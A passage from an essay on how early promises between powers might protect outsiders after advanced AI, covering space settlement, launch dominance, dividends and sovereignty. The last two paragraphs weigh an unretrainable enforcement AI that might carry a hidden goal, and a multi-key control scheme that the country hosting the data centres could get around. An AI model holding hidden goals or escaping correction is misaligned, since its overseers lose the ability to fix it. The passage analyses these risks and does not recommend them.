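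An early promise matters even more beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun gives off more energy in a minute than the minimum needed to send a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light. The probes would be hard to catch after launch. The first settlers might keep their star systems forever if settled systems are easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect. They therefore want such missions to require broad international consent, and think governments might not object to a rule about something so remote.

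The United States may have the least reason to agree. A podcast described in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* in November 2026 discusses how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. The podcast also discusses how this could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China. Most other countries would have nothing to offer in that bargain, as in the contenders' early deal. They do have votes at the UN, which would help if claims required UN approval.

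### Promises that fail and promises that last too long

Outsiders who live on dividends from a power whose economy has grown a thousandfold may have no army, court or market strong enough to make it keep paying. They would be safer if the power's own citizens held the same kind of shares and the government couldn't cancel one group's without cancelling the other's. But governments can sort people by nationality, and taking the foreigners' portion would make the citizens richer. Outsiders therefore need some power of their own as well as an income, such as a vote on changing the terms, physical control of some data centres or an AI loyal to them.

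Early promises also tend to be between governments. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot police and perfect surveillance could rule forever, and he mentions China's imprisonment of about a million Uyghurs. Yet he would offer the Chinese government a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits. His offer might prevent a war, but it could also help make that government permanent. An AI that refused to interfere with any nation's sovereignty would likewise protect Myanmar's rulers from foreigners without protecting the Rohingya from their own government.

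Paying people directly would avoid some of this. A universal dividend or computing share could go to each Rohingya refugee, including those no state recognises as citizens. Governments would probably object, and many would try to tax or seize the money. A power that insisted on paying people against their ruler's wishes would be interfering in his country, so it couldn't keep both its promise to pay them and its promise not to interfere. The promises could set a date for their own review, which would let peoples who had no voice in 2026 ask for one later, but the powers could use the same review to take the shares away.

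Enforcing a promise with an AI that nobody can retrain is itself dangerous, because neither its owner nor outsiders could correct it if it misinterpreted the rule or had a hidden goal that conflicted with it. Suppose a power whose AI can be retrained has a 20 percent chance of crushing outsiders, and making retraining impossible reduces this to 2 percent. If the AI that can't be retrained also has a 25 percent chance of having a disastrous flaw, outsiders are worse off with the protection than without it. Nobody knows the real figures, but outsiders should hesitate to ask for an AI that can't be changed until developers can show that its values are sound.

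A compromise would allow changes to the AI but require several parties to approve them. The United States might hold one key, China another and an assembly of other countries a third. Together they could fix a dangerous mistake, and the United States couldn't remove a protection for outsiders by itself. But each key holder might demand something in return for approving an urgent repair. The arrangement would also work only if the keys really controlled the AI, and the country hosting the data centres would be best placed to get around them.
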